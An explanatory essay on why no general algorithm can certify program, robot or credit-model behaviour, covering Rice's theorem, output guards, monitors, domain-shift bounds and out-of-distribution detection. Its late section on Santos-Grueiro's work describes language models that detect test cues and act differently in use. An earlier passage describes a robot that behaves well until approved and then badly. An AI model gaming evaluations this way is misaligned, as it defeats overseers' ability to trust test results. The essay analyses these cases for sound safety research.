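Some programs finish and others run forever, and it can be hard to tell which. The preprint *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved or refuted, is that no such number exists. If the conjecture is true, the search never ends and the safe stays closed. There is no counterexample below $4 \times 10^{18}$, so the program will appear harmless in any practical test, but it could still find a counterexample later and open the safe.

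The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this correctly in every case. The proof is short. Suppose somebody had an algorithm $H$ that always gave the right answer. We could use it to write a program $D$ that takes the code of some program $p$ as its input and does the following:

- It runs $H$ to find out whether $p$ stops when $p$ receives its own code as input.
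- If the answer is yes, $D$ goes into an endless loop. If the answer is no, $D$ stops.

Suppose $D$ is given its own code as input. If $D$ stops, then $H$ must have output yes, which makes $D$ loop forever. If $D$ loops forever, then $H$ must have output no, which makes $D$ stop. Both cases are contradictory, so $H$ cannot exist. The question of whether a program stops is therefore undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer in every instance. Faster computers would not help, because the proof puts no limit on how long $H$ may take.

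### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to nearly everything else that a program does. A property is behavioural if two programs that do the same things on the same inputs either both have it or both lack it. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others do not. Rice's theorem is that every non-trivial behavioural property is undecidable.

Suppose a program must never issue a loan at more than 40% interest, and let $Q$ be a program that breaks this rule. To find out whether some program $M$ stops on input $x$, we write a new program that first runs $M$ on $x$ without showing the result, then acts like $Q$. If $M$ never stops, the new program never reaches the second step and never issues a loan, so it follows the rule. If $M$ stops, the new program acts like $Q$ and breaks the rule. An algorithm that could tell which programs follow the rule would therefore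 solve the halting problem. For a rule that an inactive program breaks, such as "answer every application", the same argument works with a rule-following program in place of $Q$.

The theorem does not cover properties of the code itself, such as whether a program ever receives the entry for an applicant's group.

### The argument and its first versions

Applied to ethics, the argument runs as follows.

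1. Ethical behaviour is a property of what a program does, and some programs have it while others lack it.
2. The systems that need certificates are general programs, which can carry out any computation.
3. A certifier is an algorithm that reads a program and always returns a verdict.
4. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm returns the right verdict on every program.
5. So no certifier is right about every system.

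The conclusion follows from the premises. It means that no check that always finishes can be both sound and complete for all programs. Any such check must pass some program that violates the rule or reject some program that complies.

Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) made this argument by translating the halting problem into the question of whether a machine will harm humans, according to *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026), a preprint about language models. Pérez-Acle uses the same construction, with a program that simulates another machine and opens the safe if the simulation ends. This shows that no algorithm can sort all possible programs into harmful and harmless ones. It is not evidence that any particular machine is dangerous, or that nobody can prove a particular machine harmless.

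Pérez-Acle also asks whether the sorting fails for ethical programs or for unethical ones. A procedure confirms a class of programs if it eventually accepts every program in the class and never accepts one outside it, though it may run forever on those outside. The results differ for three kinds of rule, illustrated here with examples from lending.

| Rule | Can a procedure confirm all violations? | Can a procedure confirm all compliance? |
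|---|---|---|
| Never issue a loan above 40% interest | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whatever a secret entry contains | No | No |
| Eventually answer every applicant | No | No |

If the program issues a forbidden loan, anyone who watches long enough will see it, but no amount of watching can show that the program will never issue one. Violations involving the secret entry can stay hidden even after they happen. If the program publishes a figure for one value of the entry and nothing for the other, it may have leaked the secret, or it may just be slow in the second case. Similarly, an observer can't tell a late answer from one that will never come, so duties to act, which are a large part of most people's ethics, are harder to check than prohibitions.

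### Robots that judge other machines

*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014), a preprint about autonomous weapons, describes a robot that must judge software, as a certifier would. An engineer with a criminal past delivers new software for a railway switch, together with its source code. If the software could ever direct a train onto a track where people are working, the robot must keep her in custody. Otherwise it must let her go. There is exactly one right choice, the robot has all the information and nothing happens by chance, but no algorithm makes the right choice for every piece of software she might deliver.

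Whether the software can ever cause an accident remains undecidable even if the engineer guarantees that it always finishes quickly, in time proportional to the length of its input, because the number of possible inputs is still unlimited. For any program $B$, she can write switch software that, on receiving $n$ signals, simulates the first $n$ steps of $B$ and misdirects the train if $B$ has stopped by then. This software finishes promptly on every input, but some input leads to an accident exactly when $B$ eventually stops.

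The proof is correct, but the moral conclusion depends on the standard the robot must meet. Englert and colleagues define moral behaviour as reaching the verdict that matches what the software would do. People don't usually judge courts that way, since a judge who releases a guilty suspect for lack of evidence has not necessarily acted wrongly. The robot could also refuse to install any software that arrives without a proof of safety. This is close to what Englert and colleagues recommend, as they want producers of intelligent machines to supply a specification, the software and a proof that a computer can check.

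They also worry that governments will cite the theorem as an excuse when their weapons break the laws of war. This would be a bad excuse, because the theorem shows that every algorithm fails on some case, but not that a particular weapon had to fail on a particular case. A government that cannot establish that a weapon is safe can also choose not to deploy it.

In the technical report *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour*, van Leeuwen and Wiedermann (2021) consider an observer who can read robots' programs and watch the robots interact. Their first theorem concerns robots with unlimited memory, which can behave well while simulating another program and switch to bad behaviour if that program ever stops. An algorithm that could always tell whether such a robot will stay ethical would therefore solve the halting problem.

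The second theorem does not assume unlimited memory and looks stronger. It states that no practical device, "algorithmic or otherwise", can always determine whether what one robot tells another is ethical. In the proof, a robot can tell another to go left, which is ethical, or right, which is not. It is programmed to run the observer's device on its own situation, then send "go right" if the device predicts an ethical instruction and "go left" if it predicts an unethical one, so the device is wrong in both cases.

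The trick works only if the robot can run or consult the observer's own device. An observer who keeps the device on a separate and much larger computer is not vulnerable to it. For robots with limited memory, the theorem therefore excludes only devices small enough for a robot to use. In a related result, Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right about programs with $m$ bits of memory must itself have roughly $m$ bits or more. A regulator can usually meet this requirement by buying a bigger computer than the one in the robot.

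The report's practical advice is also doubtful. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann suggest that ethical laws should leave no room for alternative opinions, and give the example of a rule that always puts the survival of passengers first. But under their definition, a rule is non-trivial if one available instruction complies with it and another does not. A clear rule meets that condition, so the theorem still applies to it.

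A year later, Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022) turned to testing in the technical report *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots*. They first prove a counterpart of Rice's theorem for robots that run forever. The proof assumes that conduct that breaks a rule still breaks it if the robot stands idle beforehand. This excludes some timing rules, such as a duty to wait before crossing a road, but it suits most prohibitions.

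They then let a verifier choose the situations a robot faces for a limited time before giving a verdict. Their counterexample is a robot that behaves well until the verdict, then behaves badly if approved and well forever if rejected, so either verdict is wrong. This proof depends on the robot being able to see the verifier's progress and verdict. An ordinary credit model receives only an applicant's file, so it cannot respond to the result of an audit, but a system that reads its owner's email might be able to.

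### Systems that change themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, asks whether a certificate remains valid after a system modifies itself. Let $\Phi$ be a fixed mapping from each program to its next version, and suppose it makes at least one safe program unsafe. The main theorem states that, under some technical conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether $\Phi$ preserves the program's status as safe or unsafe. This follows from Rice's theorem, because preserving that status is itself a non-trivial behavioural property.

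Gumbau Mezquita concludes that even if we know a program is safe now, no algorithm can predict whether its next version will be, and that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. The preprint's own example shows that this does not follow. In the example, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer for every input, and the change removes its answers to every input except 0. No program is safe after this change, so a one-line algorithm that always predicts "no" is correct for every program that is safe now. The undecidable question is whether a program is safe now.

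Some kinds of self-modification are unpredictable in the way the preprint describes, though this is a weaker claim than the preprint makes. For example, a change could make a program stop answering from the first input on which its old version returned 0. A program that is safe now would then stay safe only if its old version never returns 0, and no algorithm can determine this for every safe program. But a developer can choose a kind of self-modification that avoids this problem. A lender can refit its model every month and keep a fixed piece of code that refuses every loan above 40% interest. The system's behaviour keeps changing, but the guarantee about interest rates lasts as long as the updates cannot change that code.

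The preprint also argues that a second AI system cannot certify the first, since a supervisor powerful enough for the task would need its own supervisor. This assumes that the supervisor must be able to reproduce everything the supervised system does, but checking a finished proof requires much less capability. A small fixed program can check a long proof about a complicated system, just as a referee can check a solution they could not have found.

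### Whether the premises fit a credit model

The premise that certifiers face general programs is false for most systems that make decisions about people. A neural network with fixed weights performs a fixed number of calculations on an input of fixed size and then stops. There are finitely many possible application files, so the question is decidable by running the model on each file and checking the results. This would take too long in practice. If the form has 10 fields with 100 possible values each, there are $10^{20}$ files, and checking a billion files per second would take more than 3,000 years.

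There is often a shorter way to verify a property of a model. For example, if a logistic model has one weight for income, the sign of that weight is enough to establish that a higher income never lowers the score. Verifying large neural networks often takes too much computation to be practical, but the amount depends on the network and the property. Better methods can reduce it, whereas no method can solve the halting problem in general.

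Pérez-Acle shows that a decidable question can still be far from practical to answer. If every program may run for only $T$ steps, one can decide whether a program opens the safe within that limit by running it for $T$ steps. But a checker that is right about every program must sometimes take about $T$ steps itself. This is again because a program can run the checker on its own code and do the opposite of the verdict, which makes the verdict wrong if it comes before time runs out. Since a machine with $m$ bits of memory can be in $2^m$ different states, a checker that is right about every program with 100 bits of memory may need roughly $10^{30}$ steps in the worst case. This bound does not apply to a credit model, because the model does not contain a copy of its own auditor, and a proof tailored to the model may be much quicker.

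According to Gumbau Mezquita, Melo and colleagues (2025) propose to avoid undecidability by building AI systems only from machines that are certain to halt on a finite range of inputs. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that a checker can decide whether one fixed finite system is safe, but argues that nobody can certify a property across all possible finite systems at once. This argument relies on Trakhtenbrot's theorem of 1950, which implies that no algorithm can determine, for every statement in a standard logical language, whether it is true in all finite structures. Gumbau Mezquita adds that checking even a single finite system can take too long in the worst case.

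The first difficulty affects someone who wants a single certificate for whatever a system may become. A lender doesn't need one, because it uses one version of a model at a time and can keep the old version running until somebody has checked the new one. The second difficulty is real, but the preprint overstates it by claiming that some checks have no method faster than exponential time if P differs from PSPACE, a standard conjecture about computing time and memory. That conjecture only excludes methods whose running time grows as a polynomial in the size of the problem, and many growth rates lie between polynomial and exponential.

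The premise about general programs is more plausible for AI agents that write and run code, keep files and call other services. Such an agent may run any program it can write, for as long as its owner pays for computing time. The halting problem is a fair model of the difficulty of certifying it, at least until the owner limits time, memory and input.

The first premise, that ethical behaviour is a non-trivial behavioural property, is partly true. If the reasons for a decision matter as well as the decision, two programs with identical behaviour can differ ethically, and the requirement on reasons falls outside Rice's theorem. That requirement may be easier to check, as with the entry for group, or harder. The outcome for the borrower also falls outside the theorem, because it is not a property of the program. Particularism does not weaken the premise, because Rice's theorem requires only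 that each possible behaviour fall into one of two classes, not that anyone can express the division as a rule.

### All programs and one program

The conclusion of the argument is that every certifier gets some system wrong, but which system that is can depend on the certifier. No single system can be misjudged by every possible certifier, because any program, including one that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, is either safe or unsafe. One of two simple algorithms, one that always answers "safe" and one that always answers "unsafe", is therefore right about it. The difficulty with a single program is proving which answer is right, and people can do this for many programs.

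A certificate, as used here, covers a named system, so its issuer doesn't claim to be right about all programs. Developers can also make a program easier to verify by avoiding loops without a fixed limit, keeping the safety rule in a small separate part of the code, or using a type of model whose behaviour is simple to analyse. Amer and colleagues mention verified operating-system kernels, the core programs that control a computer's resources. The proof for such a kernel shows that it is correct but doesn't provide a procedure for judging any other program.

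The theorems allow a certifier to be sound but incomplete, by rejecting any program it cannot verify. Pérez-Acle shows how to construct a harmless program that such a certifier rejects. For any sound set of rules for certifying programs, one can write a program that searches for its own certificate under those rules and opens the safe if it finds one. Sound rules can never certify this program, so it never finds a certificate and never opens the safe. It is only slightly longer than the rules, so making the rules longer does not solve the problem. But no bank would want to buy this program, and a regulator would lose nothing by rejecting it. How much incompleteness matters depends on whether the rules also reject systems that people want to use, which the theorem does not address.

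### Guards and monitors

A developer may try to catch bad outputs instead of certifying the whole system. Amer and colleagues study guards, which are programs that check each text a language model produces and either block it or pass it on. They call a guard exact if it blocks every forbidden text and passes every permitted one. Their main theorem is that, if the model can produce every finite text, an exact guard exists if and only if the set of forbidden texts is decidable.

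For one direction, an algorithm that decides which texts are forbidden can serve as the guard. For the other, suppose we have an exact guard and want to know whether a text $w$ is forbidden. We can run the model on one prompt after another, with every possible setting of its random choices, until it produces $w$. This search ends because the model can produce every text, and the guard's verdict on $w$ is the answer. The proof is valid. If the forbidden set is undecidable, every guard must also be wrong about infinitely many texts, because we could correct finitely many mistakes with a list and obtain an exact guard.

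Whether a guard can enforce a policy therefore depends on the policy. A ban on a list of phrases is decidable. A policy that forbids all false statements of arithmetic and no true ones is undecidable, as is one that forbids exactly the programs that would perform a harmful action. The paper proves the same for messages that lead their reader to do harm, but only for an imaginary reader who has unlimited memory and carries out any instructions perfectly. The paper notes that this is not a theorem about persuasion.

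Real language models stop at some maximum length, so they cannot produce every text and the theorem does not apply to them directly. A length limit makes the number of forbidden texts finite, so an exact guard exists in principle, if only as an enormous list. But for an undecidable policy, no general method produces the right list for every limit.

A monitor has an easier task than the guard, which has to predict from a program's text what the program will do. The monitor observes the program as it runs and can stop it before its next action. If the harmful actions are on a list, and the monitor can detect and block every action, it stops the program exactly when the next action is on the list. A lender could place a monitor between its model and its payment system to block every loan above 40% interest, whatever the model computes and whoever applies.

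Not every requirement has this form. If a letter's content would cause the harm, the monitor must judge the letter before it goes out, which is the same problem the guard has. A monitor that can only stop a program cannot make it answer an applicant. Detecting a gap in approval rates between two groups takes statistics over many decisions, because no single decision shows the gap.

### How often the errors occur

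None of these theorems sets a minimum for the average error rate. Infinitely many errors may still be rare if they concern texts or programs that hardly ever occur. Amer and colleagues show that for any probability distribution over texts, some finite set accounts for more than 99.9% of what the model produces, or any other share below 100%. With the 99.9% set, a guard that passes only the permitted texts in the set never lets a forbidden text through, and it blocks a permitted one less than once in 1,000 outputs. This holds even for undecidable policies, but somebody still has to find out which texts in the set are permitted, and no single algorithm can do so for every set.

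A low average error rate is less reassuring if people deliberately look for the errors. Suppose that 1% of users are attackers, that an attacker gets a forbidden text past the guard in 10% of attempts, and that each success causes at least \$20,000 of damage. The expected damage is at least $0.01 \times 0.1 \times 20{,}000 = 20$ dollars per use, however rarely the guard errs on ordinary texts. Amer and colleagues derive this bound from assumed rates, and it also applies to decidable policies.

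Nearly all the counterexamples in the proofs are programs written to defeat the checker, which suggests that most of the errors are provoked deliberately. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and on such adversarial ones, and found the obstruction to be "adversarial rather than typical". Random programs are not a sample of what companies deploy, so the finding does not give an error rate for real systems. Englert and colleagues also point out that it is hard to define what counts as "most" programs, because the answer depends on how one encodes programs as text.

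### An argument without data

The argument does not depend on training data, populations or change. It would apply equally to a lender whose applicants never changed, so it cannot explain why a model trained during years of economic growth fails in a recession. It also does not rule out a proof that a particular model follows a rule on every possible file, and such a proof would hold under any shift. Shift affects only averages, such as how often the guard blocks permitted texts. The finite set of texts that covers 99.9% of outputs in the source distribution may cover only 60% in the target distribution. The guard would still stop every forbidden text, but it could then block permitted texts that make up as much as 40% of all outputs.

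The argument rules out a general-purpose certifier that accepts any program, always finishes and is never wrong about the program's behaviour. No company can therefore honestly sell one, and laws should not assume that one exists. When a rule defines forbidden outputs by their meaning or effect, Amer and colleagues advise against demanding that a system never produce one. The rule should instead state how many errors are acceptable, under what kind of use and against what kind of attacker, and who reviews the cases that the system gets wrong.

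## The argument that data from one setting cannot vouch for another

The other main argument against certificates is that the available data can be insufficient to judge a model's decisions. This applies even to a model so simple that anyone can verify what it does with every possible file, because whether a decision was right often depends on something outside the model, such as whether the applicant would have repaid. The lender knows the outcomes only for some kinds of people. Its records are compatible with very different facts about everyone else, so no analysis of them can determine which facts are true.

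### Two worlds with the same records

Suppose every borrower in the lender's records had a credit history, but a fifth of its new applicants are recent immigrants who have none. Two possible worlds are identical except that all of these immigrants would repay a loan in one and none would in the other.

The lender's records are the same in both worlds, so whatever program it uses to fit a model produces the same model in both. (If the program makes random choices, it produces each possible model with the same probability in both.) The model approves or refuses each immigrant, and each of these decisions is right in one world and wrong in the other. Let $q$ be the share of new applicants who are of the unfamiliar kind, and let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the model's error rates among all new applicants in the two worlds. Then

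$$e_1 + e_2 \ge q, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \max(e_1, e_2) \ge \frac{q}{2}.$$

If the model approves 30% of the immigrants, its errors about them make up 14% of all new decisions in the world where they repay and 6% in the world where they don't. Approving half of them would make both figures 10%, and no model can get both below 10%.

A certifier who has only the same records and the same model will issue the same certificates in both worlds. Any certificate that the error rate is below 10% is false in at least one of them. To issue a false certificate at most 5% of the time in either world, the certifier can issue such certificates at most 10% of the time, even in a world where they would be true.

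The same reasoning applies to any fairness measure that depends on outcomes. The lender described earlier approves 80% of repayers in both groups. Now 300 immigrants join the 900 applicants in group B, and the model refuses them all. If none of them would have repaid, the model still approves 240 of the 300 repayers in B, or 80%. If all of them would have repaid, it approves 240 of 600, or 40%. The gap in equal opportunity is either 0 or 40 percentage points, and the lender cannot tell which. The lender can still calculate the overall approval rate in B, which is 30% in both cases, because it depends only on the files and the model. The argument therefore doesn't affect demographic parity, which compares these rates, or a proof that a higher income never lowers the score.

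The outcome can be a moral judgment instead of repayment. When a model learns from cases that people have labelled as right or wrong, as in the Andersons' method, the unfamiliar region consists of situations that nobody labelled.

The argument has four premises.

1. A share $q$ of the cases in the target distribution falls in a region that the source data never reach.
2. For all anyone knows, either decision could be the right one throughout that region.
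3. Neither the learner nor the certifier has any information about outcomes there.
4. The model must decide every case.

The region is often larger than it looks, because it includes the kinds of people whom the lender has always refused. It can also include kinds of people who are rare in the source distribution. If one applicant in 100,000 is of a certain kind, a sample of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none. But if a shift only changes the mix of familiar applicants, $q$ is zero and the argument gives no reason for concern.

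The premise that either decision could be right is the most questionable, because people usually know something about unfamiliar cases. If there is good reason to believe that between 70% and 95% of the immigrants would repay, a lender that approves them all is wrong about at most 30% of them, and the argument no longer works. The new applicants' files don't provide information about outcomes, because the files are the same in both worlds. The last premise fails if the model can recognise unfamiliar cases and pass them to a person.

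The argument rules out a guarantee about the target distribution from source data alone. It doesn't imply that the model will do badly there. One might object that the argument proves too much, since the future could always differ from the past in some way that nobody has observed, but it doesn't undermine an ordinary test on the source distribution. If the model's error rate among source applicants were different, a random sample of them would tend to give different results, so the sample is evidence about that error rate.

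### A bound on the error in the target distribution

When the two populations overlap, one can say more. *Domain adaptation* is the study of how to use data from one population to make predictions about another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, investigated this problem for cases where the target data have few or no labels, meaning recorded outcomes. Their best-known bound applies to every rule $h$ in a family of rules, such as all cut-offs on a score:

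$$R_T(h) \le R_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d(S_X, T_X) + \lambda.$$

Here $R_T(h)$ is the rule's error rate in the target distribution, and $R_S(h)$ is its error rate in the source distribution. The lender can estimate $R_S(h)$ from test loans.

The term $d(S_X, T_X)$ is a divergence between the two distributions of files. Any two rules in the family disagree about some share of applicants, and this share may differ between the source and the target. Half the divergence is the largest such difference over all pairs of rules. For example, if two rules disagree about 4% of the old applicants and 9% of the new ones, half the divergence is at least 5 percentage points. The lender can estimate the divergence without knowing who repays, by training a suitable kind of program to distinguish old files from new ones. If the program does little better than guessing, the divergence is small.

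The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest joint error, which is the smallest sum of source and target error rates that any one rule in the family achieves. It measures how well a single rule can suit both populations. Calculating it requires error rates in the target, so the lender needs to know the repayment outcomes of at least some new applicants.

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the rule with the smallest total. If $h$ is wrong about a new applicant, either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two rules disagree. The target error of $h$ is therefore at most that of $h^*$ plus the share of new applicants on whom they disagree. That share exceeds the corresponding share of old applicants by at most half the divergence. Whenever the two rules disagree about an old applicant, one of them is wrong, so the share of old applicants is at most the sum of their source errors. Adding these inequalities gives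 the bound.

Suppose the source error is 10%, half the divergence is 5 points and $\lambda$ is 4%. The target error is then at most 19%. If a concept shift has raised $\lambda$ to 40%, the bound is 55%, which is worse than tossing a coin. The lender can't tell from the new files which situation it is in. Most of the bounds listed in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) contain a term that can't be estimated from such files. According to the survey, quantifying that term usually requires at least some target labels.

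Sampling error adds to the difficulty. With $m$ files from each population and 95% confidence, the version of the bound for estimated divergences includes the further term

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2V\log(2m) + \log 40}{m}},$$

where $V$ is the VC dimension of the family, the largest number of cases for which some rule in the family fits every possible combination of outcomes. For cut-offs on a weighted sum of 10 characteristics, $V$ is 11. With 10,000 files from each population, this term alone is about 60 percentage points. With a million files it is about 7. A bound above 50% is therefore no evidence that a model does badly, but it is of no use as a certificate either.

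### Why covariate shift is not enough

Assuming covariate shift, under which people with the same file repay at the same rate as before, is not enough to do without $\lambda$, even if the divergence is also small. Ben-David, Lu and colleagues (2010) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*. For any family of rules that is simple relative to the number of possible files, and any level of divergence above zero, there are source and target populations of files within that level for which every learning method can fail. However many labelled source files and unlabelled target files a method receives, some relation between files and outcomes gives it a target error of at least 50% with a probability of at least 50%.

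For example, suppose the lender's past applicants were all teachers and all repaid. The new applicants have the same incomes, but they are all seasonal workers and none will repay. Covariate shift holds because the file records each person's occupation, and the relationship between file and repayment is the same in both populations. But the lender considers only rules about income, and incomes have the same distribution in both populations, so the divergence is zero. Approving everyone is correct for every old applicant and wrong for every new one, and the joint error of any rule about income is 100%.

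Redko and colleagues describe a more abstract example by the same researchers. Evenly spaced points on a line belong alternately to the source and the target, and the outcome is 0 at every source point and 1 at every target point. Any interval contains almost the same share of each population, so the divergence measured by rules with a single cut-off is close to zero, even though no target point ever occurs in the source. No real population is this regular, but the example shows that a small divergence does not mean the source data cover the target cases.

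A companion theorem shows that covariate shift and a small $\lambda$ are not enough either. Suppose all past applicants earned less than \$50,000 and defaulted, and all new ones earn between \$60,000 and \$90,000. Approving everyone above \$55,000 is correct for both groups if the new applicants repay, and approving only those above \$100,000 is correct for both if they default. A perfect rule exists in both cases, but the lender can't tell from the old loans which rule it is.

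The bound guarantees a low target error if the source error, the divergence and $\lambda$ are all small. Redko and colleagues point out that the covariate shift assumption is then redundant, at least when there are no target labels, and that it cannot replace a small divergence or a small $\lambda$. A certificate that lists only covariate shift and a low measured divergence therefore omits the small $\lambda$, which is the hardest condition to check.

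Reweighting, a common correction for covariate shift, gives more weight to old applicants who resemble the new ones. In the same paper, Ben-David and colleagues found pairs of tasks that look the same in the available data, but reweighting greatly improves the result in one and badly harms it in the other.

These theorems concern the worst case, so they are compatible with the modest errors that Kiefer and Mayock found when a mortgage model was used in conditions similar to those of the year it was trained on. But a lender that relies on such a record assumes that conditions will stay similar, and the source data don't establish that they will.

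### Whether a program can learn to recognise unfamiliar cases

A lender that cannot predict what unfamiliar applicants will do might at least identify them and pass their files to a person. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, ask when a program can learn to identify unfamiliar cases. The program trains only on familiar cases, then receives a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar ones in unknown proportions. It has to classify the familiar cases correctly and flag the others.

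Call each combination of familiar and unfamiliar cases a domain. Detection is learnable for a set of domains and a family of rules $H$ if some algorithm $A$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_D(A(S))\big] - \inf_{h \in H} R_D(h) \le \epsilon(n)$$

for every domain $D$ in the set, where $S$ is a sample of $n$ familiar cases, $R_D$ is the error and $\epsilon(n)$ shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. In words, with enough data the algorithm gets as close as desired to the best rule in the family, whichever domain it faces. The difficulty is the word "whichever". Ordinary learning theory can allow any distribution, because the algorithm trains on examples from the one it will face. Here, it has no examples of the unfamiliar cases.

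Fang and colleagues prove that detection of unfamiliar cases is not learnable if every domain is possible, because familiar and unfamiliar cases may then overlap. Suppose a new kind of applicant submits some of the same files as ordinary applicants. Whether to flag such a file depends on how many of each kind submit it, but the training data cover only the ordinary applicants. Fang and colleagues also prove that detection can be impossible under certain conditions even without overlap.

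They also identify cases where detection is learnable. For standard neural networks and domains without overlap, it is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. It is also learnable for images when the unfamiliar ones differ clearly from the familiar ones in both subject and style. They conclude that "we should not expect a universally working OOD detection algorithm", so different settings need different algorithms.

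In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) regard the earlier theory as too pessimistic because detectors do reasonably well on many benchmarks. They distinguish uniform from non-uniform learnability. Under uniform learnability, a single number of examples, known in advance, is enough for every domain in the set. Under non-uniform learnability, the algorithm must eventually stop and reach the same accuracy, but the number of examples it needs can depend on the domain and may have no upper limit.

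Even under the weaker, non-uniform standard, detection is impossible if all one knows is that familiar and unfamiliar cases never overlap. This refutes a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. Detection becomes possible if the two kinds of case are always more than some known distance $\tau$ apart. The method accepts a new file if it lies within $\tau$ of a training file and flags it otherwise. No unfamiliar file can lie that close to a familiar one, so the method never accepts one. It may flag familiar files by mistake, but this becomes rarer as the data grow, and the algorithm can use fresh familiar files to estimate how often it happens.

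If the familiar cases also lie within a region of known size, the lender can calculate in advance how many examples are enough, but that number can be impractically large. Suppose each file has 10 characteristics, the distance between two files is their largest difference in any one characteristic, and the region is 10 times as wide as the gap in every characteristic. Dividing the region into cells as wide as the gap gives $10^{10}$ cells, and the lender may need an example in most of them.

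| What one assumes about familiar and unfamiliar cases | Learnable in the non-uniform sense? | Learnable in the uniform sense? |
|---|---|---|
| They never overlap | No | No |
| They are more than a known distance apart | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| They never overlap, and the distribution of one kind is smooth to a known degree | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |

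The move to non-uniform learnability is only a small problem for a certificate. The lender may not know in advance how much data it will need, but it can find out when it has enough. The gap is a bigger problem, because the lender has no unfamiliar cases to measure it with. An honest applicant and one with forged payslips may submit almost identical files. Recognising unfamiliar files also doesn't help with a concept shift in which familiar files come to mean something different, as when rents rose.

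### Systems that behave differently under test

So far the system was known and the facts about the world were uncertain. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) considers uncertainty about the system itself, in this case a language model. Language models can detect cues that they are being tested. One model may follow the intended rules everywhere, while another follows them only when such cues are present.

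Santos-Grueiro calls two hypotheses about a system's values or rules *normatively indistinguishable* under a test if they imply the same probabilities for everything the evaluator can observe. The theorem assumes that the test covers a finite set of interactions, that a system may respond to cues that correlate with testing, and that there are two hypotheses under which the system behaves identically in the tested interactions but differently elsewhere. No test of behaviour alone can then establish which hypothesis is true. Each of the system's successive responses has the same probability under both hypotheses, so multiplying these probabilities shows that any given test record also has the same probability under both.

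The theorem follows almost immediately from the assumption that such a pair exists. The proof would work without any cues, because any two systems that behave the same way in every tested interaction produce the same record. The cues make the problem harder to fix, since repeating the same kind of test would not separate the two systems, however many times it was done. Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model to follow different policies depending on whether its instructions announced an evaluation. This shows that such a system can exist, but not how often ordinary training produces one.

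A simulation shows how much failure rates can differ between testing and use. An agent has to cross a 10-by-10 grid without stepping into lava. In the test, guardrails always surround the bridge, but in use they are present only half the time. A careful agent avoids the lava in both settings, while another takes a risky shortcut when there are few guardrails. Over 100,000 runs each, the careful agent failed 0.009% of the time in the test and the other 0.008%. In use, the careful agent failed 0.024% of the time and the other 48.4%.

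More encouragingly, the paper also shows that the probability of any action can differ between test and use by at most $\sqrt{2I}$, where $I$ is the mutual information between what the system observes and whether it is in a test or in use. $I$ measures how much the observations reveal about which situation the system is in. If $I$ is 0.005 (in natural units), the difference is at most 10 percentage points. Making tests resemble real use can therefore help an evaluator. But this is hardest under distribution shift, because nobody knows in advance what the new cases will look like, and their novelty may itself reveal that the test is over.

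Santos-Grueiro recommends evidence from inside the system, such as the activity of a network's internal units, but does not claim that current methods can interpret it well enough to give robust guarantees. Interpretation is less of a problem for an ordinary credit model, because the lender can read the weights and run the model on any file, including files that no past applicant submitted. These checks help establish what the model will do, but not whether the immigrants would repay, because the model is the same in both worlds.

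### What could rule out one of the worlds

Something other than source data has to rule out one of the worlds, or at least make it unlikely. An assumption about what stays the same could do this. Someone who understands why people default may have good reason to believe that a heavier debt burden never makes repayment more likely. Under that assumption, if 30% of borrowers with the highest debt burden in the records defaulted, the lender can infer that at least 30% of otherwise similar people with heavier burdens will default. Assuming covariate shift alone would not support this inference, because it does not restrict the relation between file and outcome where there are no data.

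Assumptions of this kind can be wrong. For instance, the extra risk from having no down payment had almost disappeared in Kiefer and Mayock's purchase loans by 2016. A lender can check several past years or regions and reject a relation that did not hold across them, but a relation that held through every past shift may still fail in the next one. *PAC-Bayesian Domain Adaptation Bounds for Multiclass Learners* (2022) notes that most assumptions in this field are untestable in practice, and that few researchers test them even in controlled settings where they could.

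A related approach looks for a summary of each file, or representation, that has the same distribution in both populations, and bases decisions on that summary. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) explains that many such methods are based on the bound of Ben-David and colleagues. They reduce the divergence, but adaptation cannot be expected to succeed when the joint error is large. The summary can even introduce a problem that the full file did not have. Suppose 90% of salaried and 70% of self-employed applicants repay, and the share of self-employed applicants rises from 10% to 50%. Given the full file, this is covariate shift. If the summary leaves out employment, people with the same summary now repay 80% of the time instead of 88%, which looks like concept shift. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) discusses how covariate shift can hold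 for the full input but not for a representation of it.

Data from the target distribution are more reliable than an assumption, but their value depends on whether they include outcomes. Files without outcomes show who is applying. Suppose people with low and high incomes repay, people with middle incomes do not, and the lender must use a single cut-off. No cut-off works for all three groups, but one works if applicants have low and middle incomes, and another works if they have middle and high incomes. Only the new files can show which one to use, however many old loans the lender has. Ben-David and Urner prove in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that unlabelled target data can greatly reduce how many labelled source cases a learner needs. They also prove that, even under very strong assumptions, the total amount of data required can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs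 grows.

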